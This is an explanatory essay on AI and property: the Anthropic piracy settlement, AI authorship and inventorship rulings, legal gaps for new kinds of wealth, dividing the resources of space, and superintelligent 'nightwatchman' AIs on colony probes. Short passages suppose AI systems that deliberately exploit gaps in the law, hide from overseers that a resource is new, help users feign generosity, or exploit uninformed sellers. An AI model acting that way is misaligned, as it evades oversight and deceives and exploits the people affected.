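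Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026 (ABC News, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). That is less than 1% of Anthropic's $183 billion valuation in September 2025, when the settlement became public. If Anthropic had bought a second-hand copy of every book from the start, the authors would have had no claim to this money under Alsup's ruling. An AI that followed the law wouldn't have downloaded the pirated books, but nobody could have told it in 2021 whether it owed authors anything for training.

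The outcome resembles the Michigan court's treatment of the barrel hoops. Anthropic kept its models and paid for the books, which is what accession prescribes for an honest mistake, although Anthropic knew the books were pirated. The comparison isn't exact, because the landowner lost his trees, while the authors still had their books.

Later rulings haven't settled the matter. Two days after Alsup's order, another California judge found that Meta's training was also fair use, but the record in that case contained no evidence of market harm (PayAuthors, *Kadrey v. Meta*, 2026). The Third Circuit, the first appeals court to rule on AI training, ruled against fair use. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had used thousands of legal summaries from Thomson Reuters's Westlaw service to train a rival search engine. Its lawyer told the judges in June 2026 that the ruling against it brought into question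 "the core technology of the AI revolution" (Third Circuit, 2026). But the court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and finds that copying a competitor's material for a very similar purpose wasn't fair. Ross's system only retrieved passages from court opinions rather than writing new text, so other courts may well treat chatbots differently.

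In OpenAI's New York case, still open in October, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argued that month that authors lose money when companies train without a licence, because a healthy market in training licences already exists. This argument is partly circular. Companies buy those licences partly because they might need them, and if courts ruled that they didn't, much of the market would disappear along with the harm. A judge has to decide whether authors own the right to license training before working out what they lost.

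Locke's theory doesn't settle who owns these things either. In *Locke, Meet Claude*, Frazier (2026) argues that people who tailor an AI to their own values and goals mix their labour with it, which supports treating it as their property. He also accuses film studios of using copyright to keep training data scarce. But the writers whose books were used to train the model also worked on it, in a sense, and so did the engineers. Locke's theory gives all of them a claim but provides no way to rank those claims.

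### Works and inventions with no human author

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested who owns what an AI produces by applying to register copyright in a picture with his software, the Creativity Machine, as its author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that the author has to be human. One of its reasons was that copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, which makes no sense for a machine. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Because Thaler's application claimed no human author, the appeals court did not decide how much a person has to contribute to own the copyright in a picture made with AI. The Copyright Office said in January 2025 that writing prompts generally isn't enough.

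Thaler also sought patents for a food container and a flashing light that he said another of his systems had invented. American and British courts ruled against him because an inventor has to be human. In Britain he relied on accession, arguing that he owned the machine and therefore its inventions, as the owner of a cow owns its calf. The UK Supreme Court rejected this in 2023 because the rule covers physical things produced by other physical things, not ideas. Yet Parliament had reached nearly the opposite result for copyright in 1988, when it gave the rights in computer-generated works to whoever made the arrangements for creating them.

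American patent guidance from November 2025 treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and allows a patent only if a human conceived the invention. Anyone may use an unpatented invention, but they have to find out about it first. A company whose AI invents a better battery can sell the batteries while keeping the chemistry secret, and it loses less by having no patent if it is good at keeping secrets.

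The company could also name an employee as the inventor and hope nobody checks. Existing law does guide an AI in this case, because a law-following AI would refuse to write the false application.

### Acting before there is a rule

Gaps like these matter more as new kinds of things make up more of the world's wealth. Suppose the economy becomes *G* times as large, and a fraction *s* of the growth comes in forms that existing law doesn't cover, such as AI-made designs or mines on asteroids. These new forms then make up *s*(1 − 1/*G*) of the economy. If *s* is four-fifths, that is 40% of an economy that has doubled and 79% of one that has grown a hundredfold. Nobody knows what *s* will be, and it may be much lower, since a lot of growth could come from making more houses, medicines and machines of familiar kinds. But if *s* is high, an AI could respect every existing title and still leave the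 ownership of most future wealth undecided.

How people fare depends on which rule decides who owns the new things. Accession favours existing owners, so anyone with shares in AI companies would do well. First possession favours the fastest, who would probably be AIs or the companies running them. State allocation could favour everyone, for example through an auction whose proceeds go to the public, but only if legislators are independent of the bidders.

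Speed also affects which rule gets chosen. The Causby ruling came 43 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, and Alsup's came more than four years after Anthropic's first download. A capable AI could build a whole industry on an unowned resource much faster. By the time a court heard the case, people would depend on the industry, much as the hospitals depended on the seized power stations, except that nobody would have broken the law. Any rule against the industry would look like expropriation. Bostrom's presumption against confiscation would protect it, and so would the titles reading, if the chosen date fell after the AI had taken the resource. An AI that understood this could deliberately look for gaps in the law.

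First movers don't always win. WGN lost its claim to a frequency within weeks, and Ross lost its appeal. But radio was new in 1926, and Ross had shut down in 2021, so ruling against Ross disrupted hardly anyone's life.

The waiver of 1926 suggests a better approach. Stations could keep broadcasting while Congress decided, but they couldn't claim afterwards that they had already owned their frequencies. Legislators could let AIs and their owners use a new kind of thing at once on the same condition. Their hold on it would be provisional, in Kant's sense, until a public body decided who should own it. They would also have to keep records of what they took, so that they could pay for it later. This would discourage some investment, because people invest less in things they might lose. Somebody would also have to notice that a thing was new, and the AI profiting from it might not want anyone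 to notice.

Such a waiver also has to remain effective after long use. Congress kept the broadcasters' waiver in its later laws, and television stations held their licences on the same terms, so they never legally owned their frequencies. The government still paid the stations about $10 billion in 2017 to give up some of those frequencies for mobile phones.

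## How could the resources of space be divided?

Radio frequencies are a tiny resource compared with those in space. The sun gives out about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and nobody owns the other planets, the asteroids or the stars. An AI could therefore respect all existing property rights and still take nearly all the resources in the universe.

### What the treaties allow

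The main law governing space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than a hundred countries have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. Article I leaves every country free to explore and use space, but requires them to do so for the benefit of all countries. Article II forbids "national appropriation" of the Moon or any other celestial body by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or "any other means". In Hohfeld's terms, every country has a privilege to use Mars but no power to acquire it.

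The Outer Space Treaty leaves open whether a company that mines ice on the Moon owns the ice. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own and sell the space resources they extract, but disclaims US sovereignty over the places where they extract them. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles from 2020 that more than fifty countries have signed, likewise state that extracting a resource isn't in itself appropriation. Supporters compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns the fish it catches even though nobody owns the sea.

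Critics answer that ore, unlike fish, doesn't replenish itself, so a company that mines a whole asteroid leaves nothing for anyone else. They also argue that a property title needs a state behind it, and that a state granting titles to lunar ice is in effect appropriating the Moon. Past practice slightly favours the miners. The United States and the Soviet Union kept the Moon rocks they brought home, and in 1993 Sotheby's sold a few Soviet specks for $442,500, but these samples are a weak precedent for an industry.

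The distinction between using a place and owning it matters little once machines can use all of it. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg sketched how robots could take Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the sun. On the American view, a company could do this ton by ton and own all the material without appropriating Mercury.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 would close this gap. It says that no one can own minerals still in the ground. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* explains that it also calls for an international regime to manage these minerals and share them among all countries. But fewer than twenty countries belong to the agreement, not including the United States, Russia or China, and it covers only the solar system.

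Ternier, in *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, compares two models for dividing the resources of space. One gives mining rights to states, much as the International Telecommunication Union allocates satellite orbits and frequencies. The other, which Ternier tends to favour, follows the rules for the deep seabed. A company that wants to mine metal nodules there must propose two sites of equal estimated value, and an international authority keeps one of them, mainly for developing countries. This version of "I cut, you choose" gives the authority some protection even if the company's AI has far more information about the seabed, because the company can't count on keeping the better site.

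The law changed little in 2026. On 3 November President Trump proclaimed the solar system and everything beyond it open to "a permanent presence by American citizens", but the proclamation contains no instructions or funding (Smith, 2026, *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"*). It also describes space as "the province of all humans", but Scott Pace, a space adviser from Trump's first term, told Smith that the phrase doesn't make space a legal commons.

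A United Nations working group published a new draft of principles on space resources in September, ahead of a session in April 2027. The principles won't be binding, but Ünüvar thinks they may become the foundation of international law on the subject (*Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, 2026).

SpaceX has told investors about factories on the Moon that would build satellites from lunar materials, according to *How do we settle the final frontier?* (Salter, 2026). Salter thinks private settlements may be easier to reconcile with international law than public ones. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty mentions only national appropriation, but Article VI requires governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so private settlements may have less legal freedom than Article II alone suggests.

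### How a short lead could last forever

The gap in the law did little harm while hardly anyone could reach space. AIs could change that by running factories that build more factories. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from the research group Forethought, warns that whoever seizes the solar system's unowned resources could turn a temporary lead into a permanent material advantage.

Suppose two countries send self-copying factories into space, and each country's industry there doubles every *D* years. If one starts *L* years before the other, it will be 2^(*L*/*D*) times as large when the two run out of room, so its share of everything will be

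2^(*L*/*D*) / (1 + 2^(*L*/*D*))

If two rivals grow at the same rate until they have claimed all the resources, a two-year lead gets the leader 53% of the total when industry doubles every ten years, which is nearly an even split. The leader's share rises to 80% if industry doubles every year and 94% if it doubles every six months. Afterwards the loser has no unclaimed resources left to expand into. The race could be short, since the sun's full output is about 31 doublings from the sunlight that falls on Earth.

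This assumes that both countries grow at the same rate and neither attacks the other. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses how SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could use this to lock rivals out. Rivals might respond by jamming satellites or striking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to dominate space but hold back from using them.

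People on Earth could lose influence without losing any property. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that the owner of a Dyson swarm would control the future because Earth's economy couldn't compete with it. All property rights on Earth would still be valid, but together they would cover only about one two-billionth of the sun's energy.

A race also wastes the resources the racers want, because they spend them on ever faster probes just to arrive first. Forethought calls this "burning the cosmic commons", a phrase from the title of a 1998 paper by Hanson. A probe at 99.9% of the speed of light needs about 3.5 times as much energy as one at 99%. On a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, it arrives about 23,000 years sooner. Arriving sooner is worth almost any amount of energy if the first to arrive owns the galaxy, but very little if somebody already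 has title to it.

In economists' standard model of such races, each racer's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. With *n* equal racers and a prize worth *V*, total spending is *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*, so two racers together spend half the prize's value and ten spend 90% of it. A race for space may waste less, because there may be no practical way to turn most of a star's energy into speed. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) treats the size of the loss as very uncertain.

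### What each rule would give people

About 20 billion galaxies lie close enough for probes from Earth ever to reach them, counting each as the size of the Milky Way. Dividing them by wealth would produce very different results from dividing them equally. The World Inequality Lab estimates that the richest tenth of adults own about three-quarters of the world's wealth and the poorer half own about 2%. With 5.6 billion adults, the shares come out as follows:

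| Adults | Share of wealth | Galaxies each, divided by wealth | Galaxies each, divided equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 0.001% (about 56,000 people) | 6% | 21,000 | 3.6 |
| Richest tenth, including them | 75% | 27 | 3.6 |
| Next 40% | 23% | 2 | 3.6 |
| Poorer half | 2% | 0.14 | 3.6 |

Space would be divided by wealth, without anyone proposing it, if AI companies got there first and their shareholders owned whatever the companies took. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* argues that inequality might also stop changing at that point, because equally good AI investment advice would give everyone the same return. The years just before could be the most unequal, because stock in AI companies might rise far more than anything else.

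A seventh of a galaxy is still more than ten billion stars, so even the poorer half would have more than they could now imagine using. That makes a division by wealth easier to accept, but it doesn't make it fair, because saving money for something like a house doesn't earn anyone a claim to other galaxies.

Equal shares have the simplest justification, since no one alive made the stars. But the table leaves out children, everyone not yet born, and any AIs that turn out to be persons. People may also not keep control of the shares they receive. For example, a dictator who controls a billion citizens could end up controlling all of their shares.

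An auction would give each galaxy to the highest bidder and make racing to claim galaxies pointless. The galaxies would go largely to the rich, but a government could divide the proceeds equally. The proceeds might be disappointing. If bidders spent a tenth of the world's roughly $500 trillion in wealth, the average galaxy would cost $2,500 and each adult would receive about $9,000. Later generations could reasonably regard the sale as a swindle, and might cancel it if they had the power.

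Governments could also release space in stages and keep most of it unallocated. The expansion of the universe would carry some galaxies out of reach during the delay, but the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the loss at only about one part in five billion of the total each year, or 0.00002% over a thousand years. Forethought's essay lists delaying decisions about space among the ways to keep humanity's options open. However, every country would have to wait, because one that didn't could take everything.

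### Plan A and the market in galaxies

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", combines several of these rules in *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario it calls Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The project recommends this course but doesn't predict it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the forecasters give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance.

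In the scenario's epilogue, people everywhere receive claims to space and may trade them for assets on Earth. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team left this out of the main text because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find auctions for galaxies too strange.

*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to letting people trade galaxies. The epilogue accepts that wealthy people will buy up other people's galaxies and that this may create a permanent underclass, though a rich one by the standards of 2026. The critic would be grateful for the rest of Plan A, but replies that this happens only because the plan lets people sell.

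The objection assumes that energy from galaxies could extend people's lives by powering computers that keep their minds running, whereas a second mansion adds little to its owner's life. If the length of a life depends on the energy available to it, someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one, and people with smaller shares would die sooner. This matters only if people want to live for billions of years. Some surely won't, but a person can't know today what they will want after the first million.

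The critic also worries about the years before superintelligence. If people expect to keep forever whatever they own on a certain date, they will take reckless risks to get more by then and oppose any safety rule that delays their gains. By the critic's account, Plan A describes a similar danger in dividing space by bargaining power, and suggests reserving 10% for people who behaved altruistically. The critic expects people to game any such reward. That seems right, since an AI could advise its user on how to look generous while giving up as little as possible.

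### Were Russia's vouchers the same mistake?

The critic compares Plan A to the way Russia privatised its state companies. In 1992 the government began giving nearly every citizen a voucher that they could exchange for shares or sell. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a decade a few men controlled much of the country's industry.

The comparison is partly right. Prices in Russia rose about 25-fold in 1992, so people needed cash, and hardly anyone knew what a share in an oil company might be worth. But resale explains only some of the concentration of ownership, and a ban on selling vouchers wouldn't have prevented the rest. Managers and workers got most of the shares in many companies on special terms, and several of the largest fortunes date from 1995, when the government let favoured bankers take stakes in oil and metal companies in return for loans.

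People in Plan A would also have less need to sell, since they would receive a "citizen's dividend" that, according to Alexander's summary, reaches $1.6 million per person a year by 2035. The rich could still buy most of space if others valued it little. The richest tenth own about $375 trillion today. If they spent a tenth of that on galaxies at $2,500 each, they could buy 15 billion, or three-quarters of the total. At $25,000 each, they could buy only 7.5%. The result therefore depends on whether ordinary people know what they are selling, and an AI that wanted to buy would be very good at finding people who don't know.

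The critic's main remedy is to make the shares inalienable, so that no one can sell them, borrow against them or grant thousand-year leases on them. Bans on selling organs are one legal precedent. Plan A considers a waiting period before sales but, according to the critic, treats even that as somewhat paternalistic.

Alaska offers a better test than Russia. In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's Native peoples by transferring about 44 million acres to new corporations and giving some 80,000 people shares in them. It banned sales of the shares for twenty years. As the deadline approached, many shareholders feared that outsiders would buy up the land, so Congress extended the ban but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. Alaska Natives still own the overwhelming majority of the shares. So a ban on sales can work for decades, at least when a government enforces it,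 and a waiting period gives people time to find out what they own.

A permanent ban on selling galaxies would stop some good trades, and lawyers would look for ways around it. An owner who may sell the energy from her galaxy could promise all of it to one buyer forever, which would have much the same effect as selling the galaxy. American copyright law suggests a compromise. Authors may sell their rights, but they can usually take them back after 35 years, and they can't sign that power away. If people could always reclaim a galaxy after a fixed time, someone who sold one foolishly would lose it for a few decades rather than for life.

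The critic also suggests dividing space in rounds. Governments would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now, and a future contest or civic process would assign each further shell of 1,000 light-years. Plan A raises the possibility of a similar scheme, with 10% of resources released now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. The critic's version holds back much more, because the first shell contains roughly ten million stars, at most about one in ten thousand of those in the Milky Way. But that shell includes the sun and every nearby launching point, so its owners could dominate the later rounds. The critic accepts that keeping those rounds fair would require some adjustment.

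One reader thought people would break the system by cloning themselves to collect more shares. The critic would count a person and their clones as one person. That removes the incentive, but a clone with a mind and life of its own could fairly complain about getting half a share. Another reader argued that inequality past a certain point keeps growing, because the rich use what they have to take more, often by legal means such as paying for favourable laws. The critic agreed that this could happen. This argument against selling shares is stronger than the one about lifespans, since it holds even if nobody wants to live for a billion years.

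Another reader pointed out that some people may never want to use their share. The critic expects nearly everyone to find some use for it, such as mining it and sending the output home. That might work for a nearby star, but a delivery from Andromeda would take at least 2.5 million years.

### Who would enforce a title in Andromeda?

Any of these divisions could fail because nobody enforces it. If a thief seized a galaxy, its neighbours might not hear of it for millions of years, and each would prefer that somebody else deal with the thief. Simon Lermen, in *On owning galaxies*, doubts that property titles would even survive superintelligence.

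One possible answer is for every probe sent to colonise another star system to carry an AI that stops the colony from seizing what belongs to others. The AI Futures Project mentions this idea in one sentence of its plan for space, and Forethought developed it in August 2026. The idea is named after Nozick's nightwatchman state, a government that only enforces contracts, protects people and property, and defends against attack.

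Under the proposal, no probe may leave the solar system without a superintelligent nightwatchman on board. To stay more powerful than anyone else in the colony, the nightwatchman watches heavy industry and inspects any new superintelligence the colonists build. It lets further probes leave only if they carry a copy of it and obey the rules against racing. It also stops anyone from creating suffering on an astronomical scale or setting off a physical process that could destroy the universe, if such a process exists. Otherwise the colonists govern themselves.

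Nightwatchmen could also make long-distance contracts possible. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda each agree to spend resources on something the other values. If Andy cheats, Earl keeps his own side of the bargain for two million years before he finds out. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could check on Andy from the start.

A nightwatchman AI goes well beyond a constraint on an AI's own conduct, because it also forces everyone else to respect property for as long as it runs. It would protect whatever division of space its makers had chosen, including a bad one.

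Forethought accepts that launching the probes would lock in a code of rules. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could end moral progress, but someone will get around or rewrite one that is too narrow or too easy to change. Forethought would let legitimate authorities update the nightwatchmen, for example after a vote of all the colonies, but distance would make such updates very slow. A vote that included Andromeda would take 2.5 million years to collect and another 2.5 million to announce. On the system reading of the constraint, people rely on being able to change property law. Across such distances the law in force would be very old, so the system reading would protect existing titles almost as rigidly as the titles reading.

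Forethought also worries about a single point of failure. If every nightwatchman has the same design, a bug in it would endanger every colony at once. Using different designs would spread the risk but raise the chance that at least one has a flaw. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance that all the nightwatchmen fail. With 100 designs, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, though usually only a small fraction of the colonies would be affected. Many designs are clearly better for protecting property, because a theft in one galaxy leaves the others intact, but one design is better for preventing the destruction of the universe, because a single failure could be enough to cause it.

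The nightwatchmen would need extensive surveillance, and Forethought wouldn't trust any present government with it. Forethought expects that engineers will eventually be able to build AIs that provably enforce only a narrow code, and says it would probably oppose the plan if they can't. It also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies too far apart to affect one another. Neighbours within the same galaxy could still steal from each other after that.
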